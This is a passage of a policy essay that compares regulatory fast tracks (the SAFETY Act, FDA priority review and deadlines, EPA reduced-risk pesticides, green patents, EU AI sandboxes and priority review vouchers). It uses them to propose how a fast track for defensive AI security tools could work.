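
The department designated only six technologies in the programme's first 16 months, up to February 2005. After it improved its procedures, it approved 68 more in about 14 months. The statute had not changed, so the more than tenfold increase came from how officials ran the programme and perhaps from growing interest among applicants.

The department had approved more than 1,000 technologies by around the programme's fifteenth year, according to HSToday, which called the thousandth approval a testament to the programme's success. UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate* reported another 75 approvals in 2025. The count is evidence that companies value the protection, but it does not measure how many of the technologies would have gone into use anyway, which is what the fourth criterion addresses.

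The class has also become very broad. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* includes 2026 entries for a detector that screens mailrooms for anthrax, but also for palisade fencing, the security programme at the Chicago White Sox's ballpark and an online awareness course for security guards. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* reported in June 2026 that both of Evolv's main weapons detectors now have designations. A designation is therefore a poor guide to whether a seller's advertising is accurate.

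Approving a broad range of products under the SAFETY Act does fairly little harm. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a mediocre fence, the main losers are victims who might later have won more in court, and terrorists gain nothing they can use. But an AI fast track that wrongly admitted an exploit-writing tool could help the attackers it was meant to stop.

The Department of Homeland Security keeps some approvals narrow by carefully describing what they cover. A January 2025 designation covers teams of explosive-detecting dogs that search for stationary explosives in vehicles, cargo, luggage and boxes, but expressly excludes explosives that people carry. An AI designation could likewise cover the use of a flaw-finding tool on a customer's own software but exclude its use on anyone else's.

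### The arithmetic of screening

Every eligibility test makes mistakes. Suppose 100 developers each submit one product, and 20 of the products favour defence. The test admits 90 per cent of those 20, which is 18. It also wrongly admits 15 per cent of the other 80, which is 12. The fast track then has 30 products, and 40 per cent of them do not favour defence.

The test is not especially bad. The problem is that unsuitable applicants outnumber suitable ones by four to one, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. In general,

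share that does not belong = f(1 − b) / [tb + f(1 − b)],

where b is the share of applicants that favour defence, t is the share of those that the test admits, and f is the share of the rest that it admits by mistake.

| Case | Suitable products admitted | Unsuitable products admitted | Share that does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| Wrongful admissions cut from 15% to 5% | 18 | 4 | 18% |
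| Half of the 100 applicants favour defence | 45 | 7.5 | 14% |
| Another 100 unsuitable products apply | 18 | 27 | 60% |
| Every product must also pass a second, independent test with the same error rates | 16.2 | 1.8 | 10% |

A fast track that works will attract more applicants, including some dishonest ones, so an unchanged test would admit a worse group of products. A narrow definition of which systems qualify helps by discouraging unsuitable developers from applying.

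The second test greatly improves the results, though it excludes about two good products. But the two tests have to be independent. If two groups of officials read the same sales brochure, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second group will add only delay. A laboratory test followed by an inspection of access controls would come much closer to the figures in the table.

Whether 40 per cent is acceptable depends on the stakes. With 18 good products and 12 bad ones, the fast track does more good than harm if the average harm from a bad product is less than 1.5 times the average benefit from a good one. That margin is comfortable for stadium fences but thin for exploit-writing tools, where a single bad admission could outweigh all the good ones. The second test raises the limit to nine times.

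### Who should decide

A government agency can be held to account and has access to intelligence about attackers, but it may lack technical staff or become too attached to its own standards. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified benchmark for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors.

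As a remedy, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The agencies would still make the final decision. This seems better than letting developers hire an auditor, since an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The research centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the companies they would assess. The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

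Developers know their products best and can check customers fastest. They can also cut off a suspicious user within minutes, which no agency can do. But a developer that decides alone may favour its biggest customers, and a hospital it turns away has nowhere to appeal. The best arrangement is for the agency to set the criteria and make the decision, an independent laboratory to test the product, and the developer to vet users and enforce the conditions.

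Secrecy makes all of this harder. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned in July 2026 that the government might never release its benchmarks for covered models. The newsletter hightechir pointed out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can then learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider shift in which decisions about who may use the strongest models move out of open politics.

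Regulators have good reason to keep test questions and some of the evidence secret. Developers could train their products to pass published questions, and a detailed list of feared capabilities might help attackers. Neither risk justifies hiding the criteria for qualifying. The SAFETY Act takes a similar approach, with published criteria and permission for officials to consider classified studies.

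The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital could then find out what it has to do to qualify, and arbitrary refusals would be easier to spot.

### When eligibility should end

A SAFETY Act designation lasts five to eight years. Three commenters wanted it to last at least ten years or never expire. The department replied that threats and insurance markets change, but sellers also need some certainty. Expiry affects only new sales, so a detector sold during the approved period keeps its protection permanently.

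Five years is far too long for AI. Anthropic went from the first Mythos to Mythos 5.2 within 2026. A developer can also replace the model underlying an AI service overnight, without the customer buying anything. If expiry affected only new sales, existing customers could keep using an approved service long after it had become a different product.

The SAFETY Act's rules on changes would also cause problems. Sellers can make routine changes without telling the department. They must report a change that takes the technology outside its approved description, but the change is automatically approved if the department does not respond within 60 days. This protects sellers from slow officials. Under the same rule, an agency could approve a large increase in an AI tool's offensive capability by missing a deadline.

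### A draft eligibility rule

A workable rule for AI could use the SAFETY Act's structure and fill its main gap. The time limits below are guesses, and an agency should adjust them after the first year.

1. *The applicant names the harm it wants to reduce, the defensive function of its product and the exact version it wants to use.* This is a cheap first filter, and it keeps the class narrow. A general-purpose model could qualify only for a particular defensive use, such as repairing hospital software. A company could not qualify merely by being safer than its rivals.

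2. *The applicant identifies the gate that is delaying its product and estimates the delay.* This is the SAFETY Act's fourth criterion in another form. It stops officials from spending time on products that need no approval, or whose real problem is that customers cannot afford them.

3. *An independent laboratory confirms that the product works, using tests the applicant has not seen.* The agency chooses the laboratory and pays it out of application fees, so that the laboratory does not depend on pleasing the applicant. The Evolv case shows why officials should not take a seller's word about performance.

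4. *The applicant specifies who may use the product, on which systems, and who receives its output, and it enforces these limits technically.* The flaw-finding tool could qualify as an online service that checks customers' control of their systems and sends full proofs only to the software's maker. A downloadable version that wrote exploits could not. This would shut out some useful tools that researchers share freely, which is a real cost. A downloadable scanner that only reported suspicious code might still qualify.

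5. *The agency refuses a product that would probably help attackers more than defenders under those limits, and demands stricter limits for more capable products.* The SAFETY Act has no such clause. If experts cannot agree about the net effect, the agency may approve a trial with a small number of users, which it can stop at any time. It would then have evidence from real use by the time it had to make a final decision.

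6. *The agency publishes its criteria, decides within 30 days of receiving the laboratory's results, and explains any refusal.* An applicant can start before the product is finished, and can ask a different group of officials to review a refusal. If the agency misses the deadline, the product does not win approval automatically. It keeps the place in the ordinary queue that it would have had if its developer had never tried the fast track, so a slow eligibility test cannot leave it worse off.

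7. *Eligibility lasts 12 months and ends sooner if the developer replaces the underlying model or the product's measured capability exceeds the approved range.* Small repairs need no permission, since a security tool that cannot be updated quickly becomes a danger itself. The developer may keep running the approved version while the agency examines the new one. When eligibility ends, it ends for existing customers as well, after enough notice for them to find a replacement.

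8. *An applicant loses its eligibility if important evidence turns out to be wrong, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.* Under the SAFETY Act, a certified seller keeps its special defence unless somebody can prove deliberate deception. That may be fair to a company facing a lawsuit years after a sale. A fast track has to protect people from a tool that is still in use, and an honest mistake about what the tool can do is just as dangerous to them.

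## What shorter review does to applicants, errors and the waiting line

Once a product qualifies for a fast track, the regulator has to decide how to shorten its review. In the earlier example, the fast track cut the review from six months to two. The regulator could save those four months by working faster, starting sooner, accepting some of the evidence after approval, or letting a few customers use the product while the review continues.

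### Four forms of relief

The simplest way to speed up review is to shorten the deadline. The applicant submits the same evidence, and the agency promises an earlier answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this, aiming to review priority drugs in six months and ordinary ones in ten. A shorter deadline does not reduce the work, so reviewers have to put other files aside, work longer hours or read less carefully.

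In a rolling review, the applicant submits each part of the file as it becomes ready. The maker of the flaw-finding tool might submit its access controls in month 8 and its laboratory results in month 10. If reviewers have done four months' work by the time the last part arrives in month 12, they can decide in month 14. They check as much as they otherwise would, but they waste some of that effort if the developer changes the product in the meantime, as AI developers often do.

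With provisional approval, the agency approves a product based on early evidence, and the developer must supply the rest later. For example, the FDA's accelerated approval lets a cancer drug reach patients because it shrinks tumours, and the company must then run trials to show that patients live longer or better. An emergency use authorisation is a more extreme version for crises. The agency could approve the flaw-finding tool based on laboratory tests and require evidence from real networks a year later.

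Later trials often fail to show that a drug approved early benefits patients. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval and had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. An agency that approves AI tools provisionally should therefore set an expiry date, so that approval ends automatically if the developer hasn't produced the promised evidence.

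The last form is a trial in a regulatory sandbox, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) defines as a supervised space where companies can test a product in real conditions before it goes on the market. Ten hospitals might use the flaw-finding tool from month 12 while the regulator watches. Those hospitals get protection early, but everyone else still waits for the ordinary decision.

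### What Europe's AI sandboxes waive

The regulatory sandbox began in British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). The European Union has since written it into the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to show compliance before selling them, a process called conformity assessment.

A developer that enters a sandbox agrees on a plan with the national authority, tests its system for a limited time and receives guidance on the law. If it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* extends this protection to other laws when the authorities responsible for them have helped supervise the trial.

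The developer is exempt only from fines. It remains liable for any damage its experiment does to other people, and the authority can suspend or end the trial if nobody can reduce a significant risk. At the end, the developer gets a report on its activities and their results. Conformity assessment bodies must take the report into account favourably and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent", so the time saved could range from nothing to months.

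Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, supports regulatory experiments in general. In *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025), Ahern explains that they give quick feedback and limit the consequences of failure. But in an article on the AI Act's sandboxes, Ahern (2025) warns that developers may stay away, for three reasons. They might worry about confidentiality, the authority cannot relax the legal rules for them, and completing a trial, unlike following an official technical standard, does not create a presumption that their system complies.

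Most of those standards do not exist yet. European standards bodies published the first in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) has since updated. The lack of standards could make the sandboxes more attractive for a while.

The sandboxes are late too. Every member state was supposed to have one by 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed this year moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Marcelin cites a count by Ahern that found only Spain had one running in August 2025, while five other countries were setting theirs up. Spain's began with 12 high-risk systems, and what its authority learned went into guidelines for other developers. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

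The same amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, a sandbox cannot save a developer any time in conformity assessment. Even afterwards it may do little for cyber defence, because under a recital in the Act, components meant solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The hospital's flaw-finding tool may therefore not need European approval.

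A different kind of sandbox may offer more. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of products (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Developers in these sandboxes can get temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The member states also recommended an exit strategy and a procedure for stopping harmful trials, but the recommendation is not binding.

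### Safer pesticides

If developers value speed, a fast track might also lead them to make different products. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried this since 1993 by giving faster review to conventional pesticides that are less dangerous than the ones farmers already use.

EPA considers a chemical's harm to people, birds, fish and bees, its danger to groundwater, how much of it farmers need and how soon pests might become resistant. Human health counted most in its early decisions. The company presents its case to a committee, which asks questions, votes and announces the result the same day. This usually happens about a month after the request. A company that loses has 30 days to submit a rebuttal.

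Each decision covers one pesticide for one use, and the committee compares the pesticide with the alternatives registered for that use (EPA's *Conventional Reduced Risk Pesticide Program*). A chemical could qualify for use on walnuts but not on cotton. In some cases the company must also forecast its market share over five years and name the products that will lose sales. An AI regulator could ask the developer of the flaw-finding tool for the same information, since a new scanner reduces risk if it replaces a more dangerous one but may not if it only adds to the number in circulation.

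By September 1997, companies had made 39 reduced-risk pesticide submissions, of which EPA had accepted 22 and rejected 16. The most common weaknesses in the rejected submissions included poor comparisons with the alternatives, and some of the products seemed unlikely to replace anything worse. New reduced-risk pesticides took an average of 14 months to register in fiscal years 1995 and 1996, compared with 38 months for new conventional pesticides (EPA's *PRN 97-3* (1997)). Three later reduced-risk pesticides took 17 or 18 months.

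That gap of 24 months probably overstates what the fast track achieved. EPA itself attributed the faster times only "in part" to expedited review, and a chemical with very low toxicity should raise fewer questions in any queue. The official deadlines are a better guide to the advantage today:

| New active ingredient for food crops | Ordinary deadline | Reduced-risk deadline | Ordinary fee | Reduced-risk fee |
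|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2020–21 | 24 months | 18 months | $790,737 | $658,947 |
| Fiscal years 2025–26 | 36 months | 27 months | $1,133,324 | $944,438 |

The first row comes from an archived copy of EPA's *PRIA Fee Category Table* and the second from the current version. The fast track is a quarter shorter than ordinary review in both periods, but its current deadline is longer than the ordinary one was five years earlier. A company that planned around the old 18-month fast track now faces a deadline nine months longer, though it keeps the same relative advantage over ordinary applicants. That advantage would not help a hospital facing a threat whose timing doesn't depend on EPA's review.

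Uptake has been substantial. Three of the eight new conventional ingredients that EPA registered in 2008 were reduced-risk. It is much harder to say how many exist because of the programme, since a company could have developed a safer pesticide for commercial reasons and then applied for the faster review.

### Green patents

Between 2009 and 2012, nine patent offices began to examine applications for environmental inventions ahead of others. Dechezleprêtre (2013) studied seven of these programmes in *Fast-tracking "green" patent applications*, combining the offices' records with worldwide databases of patents and company finances. The comparison with a safety review is loose, because a patent is a right to stop others from copying an invention and nobody needs one to sell a product. But the programmes provide rare evidence of which applicants ask for faster review when an office offers it.

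| Patent office | Eligible applications that used the fast track | Ordinary time to grant | Fast-track time to grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20.9% | 3.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Israel | 13.1% | 5.4 years | 2.8 years |
| United States | 8.2% | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Canada | 1.6% | 7.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Australia | 0.8% | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most applicants did not want faster patent review, even though it saves a lot of time. Protection against later rivals dates from the application, so inventors lose little by waiting. Meanwhile, they can put off fees, adjust the wording of their claims and find out whether the invention will sell. The companies that did ask for speed tended to have low revenue and fast-growing assets, which fits start-ups that need a granted patent to show investors.

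Loose entry rules caused little trouble. British applicants only had to write a letter explaining the environmental benefit, and the patent office rejected about 1 per cent of requests. Nearly all the patents were still for environmental technologies. The US office began with a strict list of technical classes, found it too restrictive and switched to a simple statement as well. Applicants tend to be honest when the reward is small and a mistaken admission harms nobody, but neither condition holds for tools that write exploits.

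Dechezleprêtre also compared fast-tracked patents with others filed at the same office in the same month. Later patents cited the fast-tracked ones 50 to 150 per cent more often, even after adjustments for signs of commercial value such as the number of countries where the inventor had applied. Dechezleprêtre concludes that the programmes spread green knowledge faster in the first few years. (If the published coefficients are logarithms, as is usual for this kind of model, the increase is really about 70 to 360 per cent.)

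An effect that large looks more like selection, because companies chose which applications to hurry and would naturally choose those that already interested partners or investors. The study shows that a fast track can speed up review for people who need it, but not that anyone invented more green technology as a result. The pesticide figures have the same limitation, so the evidence that faster review steers development is weak.

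### Errors near the deadline

Faster review is worth less if reviewers make more mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a 1992 US law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA and the FDA commits to review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined what followed in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008).

They found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before it with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved close to the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

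FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues stood by the finding. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which used richer data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines contributed to these problems by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review.

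Another possible explanation is that the drugs left at the deadline are the ones with the most doubtful evidence, because reviewers can settle easy cases early. Reviewers might have approved these drugs even with more time.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) help distinguish fast review from review under deadline pressure in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. They followed 222 drugs, of which 71 had a serious safety event after approval, such as a withdrawal or a new black box warning. Drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline had such events at 1.9 times the rate of others, and drugs with accelerated approval had them at 2.2 times the rate of others. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the rest.

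A fast review can still be careful, at least when reviewers finish quickly because the case is clear. The danger seems greater when a deadline arrives while the case is still unclear, or when the agency accepts weaker evidence. Sana Mostaghim, Joshua Gagne and Aaron Kesselheim (2017) found a similar pattern across the FDA's expedited programmes in *Safety Related Label Changes for New Drugs after Approval in the US*. Drugs from those programmes had 48 per cent more changes to their most important safety warnings than other drugs, though they also tend to be more novel and to treat more serious diseases.

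Faster review can do more good than harm even when it leads to more errors. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

This reassurance applies only partly to AI. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Mistakenly approving an exploit-writing tool harms people who never used it, and attackers who have copied the exploits will keep them after the regulator withdraws approval. Spillover could then exceed 100 per cent.

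### Who waits longer

A fast track also affects applicants who do not use it. Suppose applications arrive at an agency whose reviewers are busy 90 per cent of the time, and an average review takes one week. If everyone waits in a single line, the average wait before a review starts is nine weeks. If the agency moves some applicants to the front,

priority wait = ρS / (1 − ρp)

ordinary wait = ρS / [(1 − ρp)(1 − ρ)],

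where S is the average review time, ρ is the share of time that reviewers are busy, and p is the share of applications with priority.

| Share with priority | Priority wait | Ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 weeks |
| 10% | 1.0 week | 9.9 weeks |
| 25% | 1.2 weeks | 11.6 weeks |
| 50% | 1.6 weeks | 16.4 weeks |
| 90% | 4.7 weeks | 47.4 weeks |
| Everyone | 9.0 weeks | – |

The average wait across all applicants is nine weeks in every row, so priority only shifts waiting time from some applicants to others. When 10 per cent of applicants have priority, they each wait about eight weeks less, and the other 90 per cent each wait nearly a week longer.

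The formula assumes a single review team that takes applications in order within each group and never interrupts a review to start another. It also assumes that applications arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the same average for both groups, following an exponential distribution. If every review took exactly a week, all the waits would halve. Having several teams share one line would also shorten them. In both cases, ordinary applicants would still wait ten times as long as priority ones when reviewers are 90 per cent busy.

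The more serious assumption is that the fast track attracts no extra applications. If it brings in about 6 per cent more, reviewers will be busy 95 per cent of the time and the average wait will rise from 9 weeks to 19. With 10 per cent of applicants on the fast track, the rest would wait 21 weeks. FDA staff have complained about the extra work that priority review vouchers create.

Dechezleprêtre thought that displacement had hardly mattered for green patents because at most a fifth of applicants want a quick decision, so the programmes had disadvantaged only about 1,000 applications worldwide. Dechezleprêtre eventually proposed opening fast tracks to every technology, so that nobody who wanted speed would be excluded. This works for patents because most inventors are happy to wait. If nearly every developer of AI security tools wants a quick answer, opening the fast track to all of them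 leads to the outcome in the last row of the table.

### Staff, fees and caps

In the same example, hiring enough staff to raise review capacity by 10 per cent cuts everyone's wait in a single line from 9 weeks to 4.1. A smaller increase is enough to keep the ordinary wait at 9 weeks when the agency adds a fast track. It needs about 1 per cent more capacity if 10 per cent of applicants have priority, and about 6 per cent more if half do. The agency also needs enough reviewers to handle any extra applications that the fast track attracts.

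Regulators need to have enough reviewers in place before a fast track opens, because setting a deadline without them risks the late rush that Carpenter and colleagues described. EPA did this in the 1990s for antimicrobial pesticides such as disinfectants. It created a division with its own scientists and a team for simple applications, and it met targets that were generally 30 to 60 per cent shorter than its past review times. AI regulators are starting with few staff. The EU unit that evaluates the most powerful models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

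Applicants should pay for the extra capacity. EPA charges about a sixth less for a reduced-risk ingredient than for an ordinary one, so the company gets a lower fee as well as a faster review, and the agency has less money for the file it has to finish first. A fast track for AI should charge at least the ordinary fee and keep it whatever the decision, so that reviewers' pay does not depend on approval. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* describes draft rules for the EU's sandboxes that would let small companies in free and allow authorities to recover their costs from large ones. That is sensible if the government makes up the difference, but otherwise the free places leave less money for other reviews.

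To keep the priority group small, an agency should cap its share of reviewers' time rather than the number of applications, because one general-purpose model could take as long to review as twenty scanners. A cap of about 9 per cent keeps the increase in ordinary waits to roughly 10 per cent. The US patent office capped its green programme at 3,500 applications and closed it in early 2012 after receiving that many. An AI agency would do better to release places every month, since the most urgent defence may arrive late, and to give them first to products that address the most dangerous exposure windows.

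Deadlines also need some flexibility. EPA completed 99.1 per cent of its pesticide decisions on time in fiscal year 2017, but EPA (2018) counted a decision as on time if it met either the original due date or an extended one. EPA can also return a pesticide to the ordinary timetable if closer review shows that it does not qualify for reduced-risk status (EPA's *PRIA2 Interpretation table*). An AI agency should be able to extend deadlines and return tools to the ordinary timetable, and should publish how often it does each. A reviewer who still had questions about an exploit-writing tool in the last week could then take another month, and developers could see how often the agency met its original deadlines.

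## Priority review vouchers: a reward spent on another product

Unlike the fast tracks described so far, a priority review voucher speeds up the review of a different product from the one that earned it. A company that wins US approval for a drug against river blindness can use its voucher to speed up the FDA's review of its new diabetes pill, or sell the voucher to another company.

Ridley, Grabowski and Moe (2006), of Duke University, proposed vouchers to reward the development of treatments for infectious and parasitic diseases. Companies invest little in these treatments because most of the patients are poor. The researchers estimated that a voucher could shorten review by an average of a year, which the maker of a blockbuster drug would gladly pay for. Patients in both rich and poor countries could benefit, at relatively low cost to taxpayers.

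The original plan would have required the developer to give up its patent rights and find at least one manufacturer for the drug in return for a voucher, as Hebden reported for SciDev.Net at the time. The law that Congress passed in 2007 does not even require the developer to make the drug affordable.

### How a voucher works

The developer asks for a voucher when it applies for approval of its drug. The drug must treat an eligible disease and qualify for priority review on its own merits. The FDA may reject the request if the agency has already approved the drug's active ingredient. If the FDA approves the drug, it tells the developer in the approval letter whether it gets a voucher.

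A voucher can change hands any number of times. Whoever uses it must give the FDA at least 90 days' notice and pay an extra fee, which was about $2.5 million in fiscal year 2019, according to *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The FDA then aims to finish the review in six months instead of ten. Duke University points out that two drugs get priority review for each voucher, the one it was awarded for and the one it is used on.

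The second drug still has to meet the ordinary standard for approval. If the FDA sends it back for a second round of review, the company may lose the voucher's whole benefit. In an interview for *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a report from the think tank Rethink Priorities, former FDA administrator Murray Lumpkin stressed that buyers face this risk.

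Congress has created three programmes of this kind:

| Programme | Created | Vouchers awarded by September 2019 | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical diseases | 2007 | 10 | Permanent |
| Rare paediatric diseases | 2012 | 19 | Lapsed in December 2024; renewed in February 2026 until 30 September 2029 |
| Medical countermeasures | 2016 | 2 | Awards ended on 1 October 2023 |

The independent tracker *Priority Review Voucher Watch* put the total at 106 vouchers as of 18 December 2025. That count seems to include 16 from a newer FDA programme with different rules, which would leave about 90 for the three programmes in the table.

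The countermeasure programme is the closest parallel to a reward for defensive AI. It covered drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and nerve agents. The first two vouchers went to products for smallpox, which no longer circulates and so has almost no ordinary market. Developers of COVID-19 vaccines later earned vouchers too. David Ridley, one of the scheme's inventors, told Gosnell and colleagues that Congress should have excluded such cases, because governments already reward pandemic vaccines generously.

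### What sets the price

A voucher is worth whatever its user can gain from selling a drug about four months sooner. Gilead, a large drug company, paid $125 million for one voucher in 2014 and $290 million for another in 2016, and used them on two HIV drugs. In 2022 those drugs brought in $1.5 billion and $10.4 billion, or about $500 million and $3.5 billion every four months. Merck used a voucher valued at $100 million on a cancer drug that earned only $40 million in 2022, or about $13 million every four months. The potential for large sales explains why companies pay so much for vouchers, although these figures are revenue, not profit, and a drug may take years to reach them.

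Three of the seven developers that GAO consulted said they might use a voucher to get a drug to market before a rival's.

The price depends on the least eager buyer who still gets a voucher. Suppose six companies each want one this year, and a review that is four months faster is worth $350 million, $250 million, $200 million, $150 million, $100 million and $80 million to them. If two vouchers are for sale at a single price, that price has to be between $200 million and $250 million, so that the second company buys and the third doesn't.

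| Vouchers for sale | Price of each | Total paid to sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250–350 million | $250–350 million |
| 2 | $200–250 million | $400–500 million |
| 3 | $150–200 million | $450–600 million |
| 4 | $100–150 million | $400–600 million |
| 5 | $80–100 million | $400–500 million |

In this example, going from two vouchers to five splits the same total reward among more developers, leaving each with less than half as much. In practice, owners can also save vouchers for later, so today's price depends partly on how many vouchers companies expect the FDA to award in future.

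The highest reported price for a voucher is the $350 million AbbVie paid in August 2015. Vouchers for paediatric drugs then became common, and disclosed prices ranged from $80 million to $130 million between February 2017 and September 2019. Ridley had warned in May 2016 that expanding the scheme would lower the value of vouchers and weaken the incentive (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2016). Supply does not fully explain the prices, however, because the first buyer paid only $67.5 million in 2014, when vouchers were scarcest.

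Prices have since recovered. The tracker's latest figure, in December 2025, was $175 million. In 2026 Cyprium sold a voucher for $205 million and Denali agreed to sell one for $195 million (RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*). Egetis Therapeutics agreed a price of $190 million for a voucher it received on 28 September. The law firm McGuireWoods wondered whether recent prices were high because the paediatric programme had lapsed (McGuireWoods' *Will Congress 'Give Kids a Chance' by Resurrecting FDA's Rare Pediatric PRV*). If so, prices may fall as the renewed programme produces more vouchers, but the Egetis sale shows little sign of that yet.

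The proceeds of a voucher sale do not always reach the people who will do further research. Egetis owes about half its net proceeds to the former owners of a business called RTTI. Gosnell and colleagues traced five sales of tropical disease vouchers, and in two of them all the proceeds went to shareholders.

The voucher's price also doesn't depend on how much good the first drug does. A developer gets the same voucher for a malaria drug as for a treatment that hardly anyone receives. The innovation economist Matt Clancy told Gosnell and colleagues that, during a discussion of vouchers for animal medicines at the US Department of Agriculture, another government economist objected that their "only merit" was to hide the cost of the policy. Clancy wondered whether regulators could hold back the voucher until a certain number of people had received the treatment.

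### Whether vouchers led to more research

A voucher could persuade a company to start work on a neglected disease, or to finish a drug it would otherwise abandon. There is little evidence that vouchers persuade companies to start such work.

Gosnell and colleagues assessed four studies of the tropical disease programme. Jain and colleagues (2017) counted 32 new products for neglected tropical diseases entering first-stage human trials between 2000 and 2007, and 34 between 2008 and 2014. The second period is a year shorter, so the annual rate rose from 4 to nearly 5. But the total number of trials grew faster, so the share devoted to these diseases fell from 1.9 to 1.5 per cent.

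Aerts and colleagues (2022) used a more careful design, comparing later-stage trials of eligible and ineligible products, before and after the diseases became eligible, in trial registries where the US policy applied and in others where it did not. They estimated a positive effect, but chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about 31 per cent of the time.

Kerr and colleagues (2018) did find a statistically significant increase. The number of new development programmes for tropical diseases grew faster after 2007, with no similar acceleration for the wider group of infectious diseases. However, the Gates Foundation had begun funding this research in the early 2000s, which may explain part of the increase. The fourth study, by Bialas and colleagues (2016), counted three approvals of tropical disease drugs in the three and a half years after the programme began and none in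 the same period before. Three approvals are far too few to show whether the programme had an effect, especially since a drug can take more than a decade to develop.

Gosnell and colleagues conclude that the programme is unlikely to have had a large, consistent effect but may have had a small one. This seems fair, because the studies are too imprecise to rule out a few extra drugs, which could matter a great deal to patients. But if vouchers had had a large effect, at least the total number of trials should have risen more clearly.

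There is better evidence that vouchers help companies finish developing drugs. GAO found three studies with conclusions about the effect on drug development, one for each programme, and only the study of the paediatric programme detected any effect. That study found that the number of new drugs entering trials had not risen, but eligible drugs had become more likely than drugs for rare adult diseases to advance from the first stage of human trials to the second.

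This pattern makes financial sense, because the prospect of a voucher is worth much more near the end of a drug's development than at the start. Suppose a voucher will sell for $150 million and a company discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. If its drug has a 10 per cent chance of approval in eight years, the prospect of a voucher is worth about $7 million today. If the drug has an 80 per cent chance of approval in two years, it is worth about $99 million.

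After the second stage of trials for the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline, some people at Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, wanted to drop the drug for something more lucrative. Its supporters pointed to the value of a voucher, and the work continued. This account deserves some caution because it comes from an unnamed Janssen source in an article that Ridley co-wrote.

The river blindness drug moxidectin is a clearer case. A drug company had owned the compound and worked on it with a World Health Organization programme, but withdrew in 2011. A small nonprofit, Medicines Development for Global Health, took over and raised $13 million from an investment fund because it stood to earn a voucher. It won approval in 2018 and sold the voucher to Novo Nordisk in 2019. But by 2023 nobody had shipped the drug to patients, because the World Health Organization wanted extensive further trials. Ridley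 said the investors would not repeat the deal, because they had expected vouchers to sell for $200 million.

All seven developers that GAO consulted said vouchers had been a factor in their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. Each had earned, bought or used a voucher and so had reason to praise the scheme. Other people told GAO that vouchers often went to companies that would have developed the drug anyway, and some were awarded for drugs already sold abroad.

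The countermeasure programme also overlapped with existing public support. A 2018 study that GAO reviewed found that 25 of the 26 countermeasures in human trials already had direct or indirect public support, such as money from the Department of Defense. The study suggested that other incentives would therefore do more. It would be similarly unclear how much an AI voucher added if the winning tool had been built with federal grants.

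### The regulator changes its mind

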